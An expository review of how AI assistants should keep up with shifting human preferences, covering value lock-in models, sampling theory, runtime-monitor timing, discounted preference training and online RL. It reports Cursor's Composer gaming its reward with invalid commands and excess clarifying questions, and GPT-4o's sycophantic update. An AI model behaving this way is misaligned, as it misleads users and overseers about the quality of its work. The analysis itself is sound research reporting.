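Utility in the model is exp(−2d²), where d is the distance from the environment. The user delegates some tasks to the assistant, which carries them out according to M, so total utility is a weighted average of hers and the assistant's. She delegates with probability exp(−5g²), where g is the gap between her values and the assistant's estimate of them. Putting the lags into these formulas gives:

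| Influence α | User's lag | Assistant's lag | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.87 |

The gap between user and assistant depends only on v and λ, so it is 0.02 in every row. The user therefore delegates 99.8% of the time, whether the assistant holds her back a little or a lot. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. The user judges the assistant by how well it matches her, and it still matches her when both are out of date.

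These lags hold only if the environment keeps moving in the same direction. Tomašev and colleagues describe smooth drift in the simulations as a random walk, which often doubles back. If the direction is random at every step, the same equations give the user a typical lag of about 0.0085 with the assistant's influence and 0.0064 without it. The influence then adds a third to the lag, whereas it doubles the lag when the direction is constant. The paper treats the constant-direction lag as a lower bound for random drift. This is true only if the random drift has the same average velocity, but an unbiased walk has an average velocity of zero.

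### Recovery after a shock

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes in the environment. They measured how many steps the population needed to regain 90% of its earlier average utility after a shock of 0.8 units. Recovery took longer as α increased, and much longer when the assistant had a strong influence (α above 0.25) but updated slowly (λ below 0.1).

Another simulation ran to step 150, with a shock of 1.5 units at step 30. Users fell far behind but recovered quickly when α was 0.1, whereas at 0.5 they stayed far from the new environment and kept using their assistants.

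The equations explain both results. With the default λ and w, a user covers half the distance to the new environment in about 14 steps without the assistant's influence, 25 if α is 0.1 and 80 if α is 0.5. After 120 steps, the user with α at 0.5 still has over a third of the distance to go. She moves so slowly that her assistant keeps up with her, and her probability of using it never falls below about 94%. The user with α at 0.1 changes faster, so the mismatch is more obvious to her, and her probability of using the assistant falls to about 72% before it recovers. Tomašev and colleagues also add a setting for flattery, which makes the mismatch look smaller to the user than it is and so keeps use high.

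However, the basic model assumes that the assistant influences the user with the same strength α even if she has almost stopped using it. If influence fell with use, some users would escape sooner, mainly those who noticed the mismatch.

The basic model also produces a delay, not permanent *value lock-in*. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the effect of any shock eventually dies away if all the settings are positive. Three of their extensions produce something closer to lock-in:

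- The assistant also filters what the user learns about the world. If half of what she learns from is the assistant's estimate of her own values instead of the environment, her lag at the default settings rises from 0.08 to 0.18. As the share approaches 100%, the lag grows without limit.
- The developer gives the assistant fixed values of its own, so that M is pulled towards them as well as towards the user. If both pulls have a strength of 0.1, the user settles halfway between the environment and the developer's values, and stays there even if the environment stops moving.
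- Institutions adapt to what people currently value. If they do so at the rate at which users learn, the environment moves at half its outside speed without the assistants' influence and at a third with it. Tomašev and colleagues call this *double stagnation*.

Carroll and colleagues say that reward lock-in, which can keep Bob from changing, could overlap with societal lock-in if AI systems became pervasive and people used them for long periods. Double stagnation is one way that could happen.

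Tomašev and colleagues propose reducing α when a user is far from the environment and restoring it once she has caught up. In their simulation this lets her catch up, but if the assistant's estimate stays near the old values, it pulls her back toward them when α returns to normal. Raising λ at the same time prevents this. Both adjustments depend on how far the user is from the environment, which the assistant would have to infer from indirect signals.

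### Whether stronger alignment always costs utility

Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under constant drift, total error rises with every increase in α, which they call "alignment strength". This result doesn't show that better-aligned assistants are worse for their users.

Alignment in the usual sense doesn't depend on α in this model. The accuracy of the assistant's estimate depends on λ, and the assistant carries out delegated tasks faithfully whatever α is. α only changes how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards her past values. The paper acknowledges that its use of "alignment" may not be standard. More accurately, the theorem shows that pulling people towards their past is harmful when the world keeps moving in one direction. Since α has no benefit in that calculation, the conclusion is close to an assumption.

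Even this narrower result depends on leaving random changes in users' values out of the model. When those changes are included and the environment is fixed, the assistant's influence steadies the user's values, and at the default settings it reduces their mean squared distance from the environment by about 40%. This is the usual trade-off between noise and drift, with the assistant's memory acting as the averaging window. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that strong alignment provides consistency when the environment is static or changes very slowly.

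Raising the update rate λ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the user's lag from 0.08 to 0.048. Fast updating has no downside in the model because the assistant observes the user's values without error. A real assistant gets noisy answers, and with a high λ it would mistake a bad mood for a new set of values.

The model also defines the environment's values as the right ones. If a society becomes steadily more hostile to a minority, the users who adopt the hostility fastest get the highest utility in the model, and an assistant that slows them down counts as harmful. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish harmful drift from useful drift, and that a pull towards past values could protect people from some catastrophes. Falling behind the target is harmful only if the target is worth following, which the model can't determine.

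No real users took part, so the default settings are not estimates of how people behave, and a step has no fixed length in days or months. The persuasion experiments can't be used to estimate α either, because they measured movement towards a position the researchers chose, not towards the person's own past views. A company could test for the effect by randomly assigning users an assistant that updates its profile of them either weekly or yearly. If the model is right, the values of users with yearly updates should change more slowly after the same event.

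## What sampling theory says about how often to look

A company that hires raters or runs a survey gets its judgements in batches, so it has to choose a *sampling interval*, the time between one measurement and the next. Engineers who record sound or temperature face the same choice, and signal processing has an exact theorem about it. The theorem explains a serious mistake that a fixed schedule can cause, but its assumptions mostly don't hold for human preferences.

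### The sampling theorem

A signal is any quantity that varies with time, such as the share of users who prefer long answers. Mathematicians describe a signal as a sum of smooth waves, each with a *frequency*, the number of cycles it completes in a given time. The Nyquist-Shannon theorem applies to signals that have a highest frequency:

If a signal contains no frequency above B, then evenly spaced samples taken at a rate greater than 2B determine its value at every moment.

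"Every moment" includes the times between samples. If the samples are h days apart and h is less than 1/(2B), the value at time t is:

x(t) = Σ x(nh) · sinc((t − nh)/h)

Here sinc(u) is sin(πu)/(πu), with sinc(0) equal to 1, and the sum runs over every whole number n, negative and positive.

A rate of exactly 2B is not enough. *Temporal Aliasing* (Koehl, 2026) illustrates this with pictures of a clock's minute hand. One picture every five minutes captures the motion. With one every 30 minutes, the hand alternates between two positions, and nobody can tell which way it is turning. With one every 55 minutes, it seems to run backwards.

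This limit is easy to get wrong. *The relevance of the cross-wavelet transform in the analysis of human interaction*, a psychology tutorial, recommends measuring self-esteem once a month if it rises and falls in a two-month cycle. But if a person's self-esteem passes through its average on the first of every month, measurements on that date will show no change.

### A weekly cycle that looks like a slow trend

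*Aliasing* is a false slow pattern that appears when someone measures a fast change too seldom. Suppose more users prefer long answers at weekends, when they have time to read. The share follows a weekly wave around an average of 60%:

share on day t = 60 + 10 cos(2πt/7)

Day 0 is a Saturday. A company that measures every seven days gets the same reading each time and concludes that preferences are constant. Its estimate of the average is also wrong: 70% if it measures on Saturdays and 51% if it measures on Tuesdays.

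If it measures every eight days, each reading falls one weekday later than the last:

| Day | Weekday | Share who prefer long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Saturday | 70% |
| 8 | Sunday | 66% |
| 16 | Monday | 58% |
| 24 | Tuesday | 51% |
| 32 | Wednesday | 51% |
| 40 | Thursday | 58% |
| 48 | Friday | 66% |
| 56 | Saturday | 70% |

These readings fit a smooth 56-day cycle perfectly. The false frequency is the difference between the preference's frequency and the measurement frequency, 1/7 − 1/8 = 1/56 per day. Measuring every six days would produce a false 42-day cycle, with the weekdays in reverse order.

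After the first month, the company might train its assistant to give shorter answers, then release the new version just as the readings recovered. The weekly average preference would have stayed the same throughout.

To follow this wave, the company has to measure at intervals shorter than 3.5 days. A real weekly pattern would need more frequent measurements, because a sharp difference between Friday and Saturday also contains faster waves. However, the theorem's rate is sufficient but not always necessary. If the company already knows that the pattern repeats every week, it can take seven readings eight days apart and sort them by day of the week to get one reading for each day.

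### Weekly and seasonal cycles in real data

AI systems may have weekly cycles. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent the same physics problem to one fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They scored the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.632, with no significant trend over the three months.

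Tschisgale and Wulff found six statistically significant cycles. One lasted 7.3 days. Two others, one shorter and one longer than 24 hours, were roughly what you would expect from a daily rhythm that varied over the week. They attribute about 20% of the variance to the six cycles and suggest server load could be the cause, since a provider may save computation at busy times by sending requests to compressed versions of a model.

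The 20% figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so the average of ten answers would have a variance of about 0.0068 by chance alone. The six cycles have amplitudes of about 0.015 each, which gives them a combined variance of only about 0.0007, roughly a tenth as much. If the significance threshold was set for each frequency separately, a few peaks would also cross it by luck. The study is a good reason to vary the hour and weekday of an evaluation, but it covers one model and one problem and doesn't reliably estimate how large such cycles are.

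Human values may change with the seasons. *Seasonal cycles in basic human values* describes Hohm and colleagues' analysis of more than a decade of US data. Americans endorsed loyalty, authority and purity most strongly in spring and autumn, and least in midsummer and midwinter. Care and fairness showed no consistent seasonal pattern. Surveys every April, or every April and October, would miss this cycle. Because the cycle repeats twice a year, four surveys a year would only reach the theorem's limit.

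### Where preferences break the theorem's assumptions

Applying the theorem requires knowing the signal's highest frequency, and preferences have no obvious one. A scandal can change opinion overnight, and a sudden jump contains waves of every frequency. For a signal with a strict upper frequency limit, an exact record of any short stretch determines its whole future. If preferences had such a limit, a perfect record of them in January would be enough to predict how users will react to the news in September.

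A company can fix this problem for cycles. Engineers usually filter out fast changes before they sample, and a company can do something similar by spreading its ratings evenly over a week and averaging them. In the example, it would get 60% every time. It could no longer see the difference between weekdays and weekends, but it would also stop mistaking that difference for a trend.

Random timing also helps. *Wearable-Based Affect Recognition*, a review that includes advice on asking people about their emotions in daily life, suggests dividing the study into sections and asking at a random moment in each. A weekly cycle then adds scatter to the readings instead of a smooth false trend. But neither averaging nor random timing can rule out a brief shock between two measurements.

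The theorem also assumes that each sample is exact. An approval rate of 80% from 1,000 independent ratings has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. More ratings reduce this error, and windows and discounting can combine noisy judgements from different dates. A company that pays for 1,000 ratings every Monday can instead collect about 143 a day, which gives an equally precise weekly average and avoids the bias of always measuring on the same weekday.

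A harder problem is that the reconstruction formula uses later samples as well as earlier ones. Halfway between two samples, it gives a weight of 0.64 to the nearest sample on each side and −0.21 to the next one out, so half the total weight falls on samples the company doesn't have yet. A researcher describing last year's changes can wait for them, but an assistant that has to answer today must either predict the current preference or use the last measurement. The cross-wavelet tutorial also recommends a record that covers at least two of the longest cycles, which means at least two years for a yearly cycle.

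Measurement can also change the people who answer. This matters in psychiatry, where *Optimizing the frequency of ecological momentary assessments using signal processing* examines how often to ask people about symptoms of depression. The review on wearables advises researchers to ask as often as they can without overloading participants, and suggests about five times a day. A company can reduce the problem by asking different people each time.

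No survey design removes the influence of the AI itself. If a company retrains its assistant after every measurement and the assistant then changes what its users want, as Alice's did, each result depends partly on when the earlier measurements took place. The analogy with signal processing no longer holds, because the curve being sampled would have been different without those measurements. The company can also measure a comparison group that uses a plain assistant, but that group's curve describes different people.

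Finally, the theorem doesn't cover what happens after a measurement. If a company needs 30 days to retrain and test a model, every new version is based on preferences that are at least 30 days old at release. Measuring more often doesn't shorten that delay. A company that has to act on current preferences therefore needs to know how wrong its last measurement has become.

### Keeping the last measurement until the next one

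A *random walk* is a better model for a preference that wanders unpredictably. Each day the preference changes by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance q. The variances add up, so an exact measurement that is t days old has an expected squared error of qt. *Sampling for Remote Estimation of the Wiener Process over an Unreliable Channel* (2023) gives this result in units where q is 1, for any schedule that ignores the signal: the expected squared error equals the age of the last sample. If the company measures every h days, the age rises from 0 to h and averages h/2, so:

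mean squared error = qh/2

For example, let the preference be the score difference between long and short answers in the Bradley-Terry model, with q equal to 0.01, so that a typical change is 0.1 a day. The company will tolerate a mean squared error of 0.04, which is a typical error of 0.2. With an error that size, the model could predict that 55% of raters prefer the long answer when they are evenly split. Setting 0.01h/2 equal to 0.04 gives h = 8, so the company should measure every eight days.

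This formula has no critical rate like the one in the sampling theorem. Halving the interval halves the error, and the company has to decide how much error it can accept.

Noise and delay also use up that allowance. If each measurement has an error variance of 0.02, only 0.02 is left for drift, and the interval shrinks to four days. If the measurements are exact but the company takes four days to act on them, drift during the delay adds 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, which uses up the whole allowance however often the company measures.

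### Measuring when something has moved

A fixed schedule wastes measurements when little has changed and reacts late when a lot has. The company could instead update its estimate whenever the preference has moved a distance d in either direction from the last recorded value. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) analysed a random walk that a controller resets to zero whenever it reaches such a threshold. The error in the company's estimate behaves the same way.

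The squared error grows by q a day on average and equals d² at the threshold, so the average time between updates is h = d²/q. Over time, the errors have a triangular distribution that peaks at zero and falls to nothing at d and −d. The variance of this triangle is d²/6. Substituting qh for d² gives:

mean squared error = qh/6

This is a third of the error of a fixed schedule with the same average number of updates. If the company tolerates an error of 0.04, it can set d at about 0.49 and update every 24 days on average, instead of every eight. Åström and Bernhardsson also report an advantage by a factor of 4.7, but that compares the threshold method with a conventional controller that spreads each correction over the whole interval. The factor is three when both methods reset the error immediately.

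However, someone has to watch the preference constantly to know when it has moved by 0.49. In *On LQG-Optimal Event-Based Sampling*, Thelander Andrén (2020) describes triggers of this kind as reacting to constantly monitored variables. That suits a wireless sensor, which can monitor temperature using little power and save its battery by transmitting less often. With human preferences, the measurement is the expensive part. Extending the interval from eight days to 24 saves no money if the company has to survey its users every day to find out whether a survey is due.

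The company therefore needs an easily measured signal that changes with the preference, such as the share of answers that get a thumbs-down or that users ask the assistant to rewrite. *Event-triggered evaluation* starts when such a signal crosses a threshold rather than on a fixed date. The company doesn't have to check the signal continuously. According to Åström and Bernhardsson's formula for frequent checks, checking once a day with the same threshold would raise the error in the example only from 0.040 to 0.048.

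An easily collected signal doesn't help with changes it misses. Bob won't complain about conspiracy theories once he believes them, and users in Tomašev and colleagues' trust trap keep relying on an outdated assistant. The review on wearables recommends letting people file a report whenever they feel a change, as well as answering scheduled questions. A company could likewise combine a trigger for changes that users notice with a slower fixed schedule for the rest.

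The threefold advantage also depends on the model. Thelander Andrén shows that it is an upper bound for more complex systems and warns that a badly designed trigger can do worse than a fixed schedule. If a preference has n independent parts that wander equally fast and matter equally, the advantage is 1 + 2/n, which is only 1.2 with ten parts. At the same tolerance for each part, the company would then update every 9.6 days instead of every eight. If a preference moves steadily in one direction, the threshold has no advantage, because the crossings come at regular intervals.

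Later work relaxes two of the other assumptions. *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* extends the result to noisy measurements. Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu (2017), in *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel*, let each sample arrive after a random delay. They prove that the best policy still uses a threshold, which depends partly on how much the signal varies during the delay. This policy's error can be much smaller than that of a fixed schedule, or of a policy that samples again as soon as the last sample arrives.

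### How long a shock goes unnoticed

Some preferences hardly move until an event changes them suddenly. If the event is equally likely to happen at any moment between two measurements, the mean delay before the next measurement is half the interval. With measurements every 30 days, the mean delay is 15 days.

The delay is longer if a measurement can miss the shock. When each one detects it with probability p, independently of the others, the company needs an average of 1/p − 1 extra measurements:

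mean delay = h/2 + h(1/p − 1)

If each survey has a 50% chance of detecting the shock and the company runs one every 30 days, the mean delay before detection is 45 days. Smaller surveys every 15 days would raise the mean delay to 52.5 days if each had only a 25% chance of detecting the shock. A temporary shock can also begin and end between measurements. If measurements are 30 days apart, a shock that lasts three days has a 10% chance of coinciding with one.

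The average delay between a shock and the next measurement is half the measurement interval only if the timing of the shock is unrelated to the schedule. If a company evaluates its assistant on the first of each month and releases new versions on the second, a fault in a new version goes unmeasured for almost a month. The company can avoid this delay by evaluating each version when it comes out, without measuring more often overall.

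### How often data centres need to measure

Data centre operators have to choose how often to record temperatures, errors and traffic on large numbers of devices. *Towards a Cost vs. Quality Sweet Spot for Monitoring Networks* (Yaseen, Arzani and colleagues, 2021) examined these choices at a large cloud provider and found that operators often relied on default settings and "gut feelings".

They split each record's signal into frequencies and, starting from the lowest, added up the energy, which depends on the squared size of each wave, until they had 99% of the total. They took twice the highest frequency included as the required sampling rate. The 99% cut-off was meant to exclude measurement noise. If reaching it took every frequency, they assumed the record was probably aliased already.

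The study covered 1,613 pairs of a metric and a device. In 89% of them, the provider was sampling faster than necessary, and in a fifth of the examples it could have cut the rate by a factor of about 1,000. In about 11%, it seemed to be sampling too slowly, although noise or corrupted data might explain some of these cases. The required rate for temperature ranged from about once every two weeks on one device to once every five or six minutes on another, and it could also change over time on the same device.

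An aliased record doesn't show how fast the signal actually changes. Yaseen and colleagues therefore propose measuring at two rates whose ratio isn't a whole number and comparing the results. In the weekly example, a company could run one survey every seven days and another every eight. The seven-day survey would show a constant preference and the eight-day survey a 56-day cycle, so the company would know it was measuring too slowly. It could then raise both rates until the results agreed, and lower them when preferences changed more slowly.

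This procedure is more useful for preferences than the theorem alone, because it doesn't require anyone to know the highest frequency in advance. But it works best with a dense record, which is easy to collect from a temperature sensor and hard to collect from people. A company could survey different users every day for three months, then use the results to choose a less frequent schedule. The daily surveys would reveal a weekly cycle, but three months is too short to reveal a yearly one.

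The 99% cut-off is also a poor rule for rare failures. Suppose approval swings five points above and below its average every week and, once a year, drops by a further 30 points for an hour. That hour contributes less than 1% of the year's variation, so a sampling rate set by the rule could miss it. Yaseen and colleagues call events that have never happened before perhaps the hardest case, and suggest sampling faster than the estimate requires. They add that recurring faults usually matter more to operators. That is reasonable for a network link, but an AI system could do serious harm the first time it fails.

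Yaseen and colleagues also ask when operators can rely on *ergodicity*, the condition that following one device for a long time gives the same statistics as looking at every device at once. The equivalent assumption can fail for users. If half of them prefer long answers on weekdays and the other half at weekends, the population average stays the same. A developer who gives everyone the same style could measure that average once a year, but one whose assistant adapts to each user would have to measure each user's preference several times a week.

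### Sampling theory in AI alignment

Little work seems to apply sampling theory directly to AI alignment. One example is the "Sampling-Rate Hypothesis", an unreviewed proposal that Naing posted on the open research repository Zenodo in 2026. It concerns runtime oversight, in which a monitor watches an AI system at work and interrupts it if necessary. Naing argues that a monitor can make the system safer only if it observes, interprets and intervenes fast enough to keep up with a hazard as it develops.

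This is a sensible condition, but it compares delays and doesn't use the Nyquist-Shannon theorem, because a monitor doesn't have to reconstruct the agent's behaviour between checks. For example, an AI agent might delete a database ten seconds after the first visible sign that it is about to. A monitor that checks every four seconds and takes three more to respond will stop it within seven seconds of that sign. One that checks every second but takes twelve to respond will always be too late.

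In a separate toy simulation, Naing compared eight monitoring set-ups. More frequent checks led to more safe stops, but slow responses could cancel the benefit, and monitors that recognised hazards poorly raised too many false alarms. Naing describes the simulation as a consistency check, not as evidence about deployed systems. The hypothesis covers hazards that develop while a system is running, so it gives no interval for re-measuring human preferences that change over weeks or years.

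## Retraining models on fresh human feedback

A new survey of what people want affects an assistant's users only after the developer changes the assistant, usually by retraining it. When retraining, the developer has to decide how much old data to keep and which user reactions to learn from.

### What one update involves

In an update, the developer repeats the original training steps with new judgements, then checks whether the model has become worse at anything else.

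*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early chat model, describes this routine in detail. Annotators wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, chose the better one and rated how much better it was. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons in weekly batches and held back 1,000 from each batch to test its reward models. It trained five successive versions of the chat model this way. The final reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 63% of the held-back helpfulness comparisons, and on 81% of those where they rated one answer significantly better.

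Anthropic worked at a similar pace a year earlier. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated their reward and language models roughly every week. Crowdworkers then talked to the new versions and supplied the next comparisons.

Both companies ran weekly rounds because the language model's answers kept changing, and the rounds would have been necessary even if every rater's preferences had stayed the same. Meta found that its reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" unless it is also trained on the new answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, traces errors at high scores to the same cause, since the initial model's answers mostly deserve low scores.

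Bai and colleagues tested the benefit of fresh feedback by training two models on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first model's comparisons were all between early models' answers, while the second's were drawn equally from three stages of development. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. This is good evidence for collecting feedback on the latest model's answers but weak evidence about preference drift, because the newer comparisons also involved better answers.

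Better answers are also harder to rank. Anthropic's final reward model predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices between early answers, but only 67% of their choices between the latest ones.

Meta kept working in rounds. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, usually with the best model from the previous round, and used its reward model to pick the best answer for further training. *RLHF Deciphered* describes repeated rounds as effective but expensive and slow.

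### Skills lost between rounds

Training on new data can make a model worse at things it used to do well, which researchers call *forgetting*. Meta trained its third version of Llama 2 only on answers from the second. The third version was better overall but worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures. Researchers had noticed the loss by examining the model's writing, and a set of tests without poems would not have shown it.

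Older comparisons can also keep the reward model accurate on a wider range of answers. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Meta kept about 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the training data throughout. Meta saw no harm from them and thought they might make it harder for the chat model to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. In each round, Anthropic trained a new model on old and new data together instead of continuing to train the same one.

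These methods preserve old opinions along with old skills, so they bring back the problem of pooling comparisons from periods when people wanted different things.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

Son and colleagues' method, *Non-Stationary Direct Preference Optimization* (NS-DPO), keeps old comparisons but reduces their influence. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. DPO instead scores an answer by how much more likely the language model makes it than an earlier reference model does:

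score of answer a = τ · log[π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)]

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model, respectively, give answer a to prompt x, and the setting τ limits how far training moves the model from the reference. Training raises the score of the answer the rater chose relative to the one she rejected.

Son and colleagues let the reward in the Bradley-Terry model depend on the date t, so that r(x, a) becomes r(x, a, t). They want the language model to fit preferences at the present date T, so they multiply the usual penalty for each comparison by a weight that shrinks with its age:

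loss = Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · [−log σ(h)]

The difference h is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)) is the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice. The method adds only one setting, the discount γ, which is between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

Suppose a company has equal numbers of comparisons from 100 past dates and sets γ to 0.95. Comparisons from date 100 get a weight of 1, those from date 50 get 0.077, and those from date 1 get 0.006. If the model scores the rejected answer one point above the chosen one, the penalty is 1.31 for a comparison from date 100 and 0.10 for one from date 50.

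Suppose raters at first prefer detailed answers to short ones by a score difference of 1, then reverse their preference. The table shows the score difference each method would learn, where a positive number means detailed answers score higher.

| When raters reversed | True difference now | Equal weights | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After date 50 | −1 | 0 | −0.84 |
| After date 80 | −1 | +0.57 | −0.27 |
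| Never | +1 | +1 | +1 |

After the late reversal, weighting all dates equally still favours the wrong style, while discounting older data favours the right one, but by only about a quarter of the true margin. If raters never reverse, discounting makes the estimate as noisy as one from about 39 dates of equally weighted data.

Son and colleagues also bound the regret, which here is the gap in expected reward at date T between the best model and the trained one. Ignoring logarithms, the bound is of order:

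d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4)

Here d is the number of features that describe an answer, n is the number of comparisons, and B is a limit on the total distance that the best parameters move. For a given B, sixteen times as many comparisons would halve this bound. Standard bounds for fixed rewards are of order n^(−1/2), so the same increase would reduce them to a quarter.

The guarantee covers a simplified class of models. It requires comparisons from every date, so a larger n means a longer record. Under steady drift, B grows in proportion to the record's length. The bound then rises with n^(1/4) and gives no useful guarantee.

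The discount that gives this bound is γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), which requires knowing B in advance. In Son and colleagues' first experiment, with eight features and about 100 dates, the best parameters make a quarter turn, so B is about 3.1 and the formula gives a γ of about 0.94. The choice hardly mattered, since accuracy stayed above 80% for values from 0.5 to 0.97. Ordinary DPO did worst. A sliding window eventually did about as well as discounting but took more training steps.

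### Drifts that researchers made themselves

The other experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and measured how often the trained model's scores ranked the preferred answer higher on comparisons it had not seen. In one, the labels began with US answers to questions about global issues and gradually changed to answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO got more than 60% right, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored dates. Adding the date to each prompt made no meaningful difference.

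Son and colleagues used reward models to label two other data sets. In the first, they switched from one reward model to another, and in the second, from a helpfulness score to a safety score. NS-DPO led by up to 20 percentage points when most labels had flipped and the switch came late, and by more than 10 points when the scoring shifted gradually from helpfulness to safety.

Son and colleagues simulated all of these drifts. The survey answers came from real people, but the simulation switched from American to German respondents, which is different from Americans changing their minds.

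The simulated changes were also large. In one set of tests, ordinary DPO did about as well as NS-DPO when 70% or fewer of the labels flipped. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change in no more than 5% of their survey respondents on any question. In the helpfulness and safety experiment, the researchers also gave old labels very little weight by setting γ from the date of the switch, which a company would have to estimate.

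A single discount also ignores differences between subjects. With γ at 0.95, a comparison of rhyming poems from date 20 has less than 2% of the weight of a new one, although people's standards for a rhyme probably haven't changed. A company could keep old comparisons at full weight in subjects like this and discount them only where returning raters have changed their answers. It would still have to choose how fast to adapt. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists the relation between the speed of reward adaptation and the learner's stability as unresolved.

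### Training on live reactions

Cursor, a code editor, updates some of its models much faster. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. In September 2025 the model handled more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect programmers' reactions for the next training step. According to Jain, most other providers release a new model every few months.

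A simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a programmer will accept with probability p, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both changes are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was mostly fewer unwanted interruptions.

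The updates are this fast, again, because the model changes. The training method requires reactions to suggestions from the current version, and each update makes the previous reactions slightly out of date. Fast updates would also follow changes in programmers' habits, but Jain doesn't measure those changes. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that works the same way and compares acceptance rates before releasing the new model.

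Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that new versions were released as often as every five hours, after each passed regression tests. In a randomised comparison, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

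Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

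Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating easier to catch, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. This holds for broken commands but is less convincing for faults that users like, such as flattery. Even in Composer's case, Cursor found the excessive questions by monitoring the rate of edits.

### Why code completion can change faster than advice

A programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion almost at once. Her choice is close to what the model's developer wants to know, and a bad suggestion usually takes only a moment of her attention. At 400 million requests a day, a two-hour cycle covers about 33 million requests, enough to detect small changes in the acceptance rate.

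Someone who asks whether to leave her job may not know for six months whether the advice was good. A model updated every two hours would go through more than 2,000 updates in that time. The developer could train on her immediate reaction, but she might have liked the answer because it agreed with her.

Most Composer users react within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring feedback every few hours or less often. They also expect that feedback to be clearer, since users will judge a finished result. Advice about health or relationships may never produce such a clear result, and the advice itself may change how the user judges the outcome.

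### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025, then withdrew because it flattered users, tested whether newer feedback makes a better assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts of it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

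Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy* (the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their own interests).

Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while signals based on users' approval score the flattering answer two points higher. If one change gives the approval signals 20% of the weight, the honest answer still scores 0.4 points higher overall (0.8 − 0.4). If a second change raises their share to 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher (0.8 − 0.6).

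The checks before release missed the problem. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results and launched the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

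In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to treat personality and other behavioural problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

The episode is a clear counterexample to the claim that fresher feedback always improves alignment. It doesn't show that freshness caused the harm, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated them. OpenAI's explanation concerns the kind of feedback it used. A thumbs-up for flattery is a poor guide to a user's interests, however recent it is.

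Recent information did help OpenAI find the fault, because monitoring revealed within three days of the start of the rollout what earlier tests had missed. But those tests included a trial with real users, so the same kind of evidence had first misled the company. OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This environment drift made the lack of a sycophancy test matter more.

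### Updating memory instead of the model

An assistant can also adapt without retraining. It stores notes about a user from earlier conversations and adds the relevant ones to its input when she returns. If she becomes a vegetarian, the assistant can replace its note about her diet. The update takes seconds and applies only to her. It doesn't change the model itself, so it can't weaken unrelated skills such as rhyming.

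OpenAI saw cases where a model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) cites findings that personal details can make an answer distracting or intrusive. Its remedy is to show users answers that use the same memories in different ways and train a reward model on which ones they prefer.

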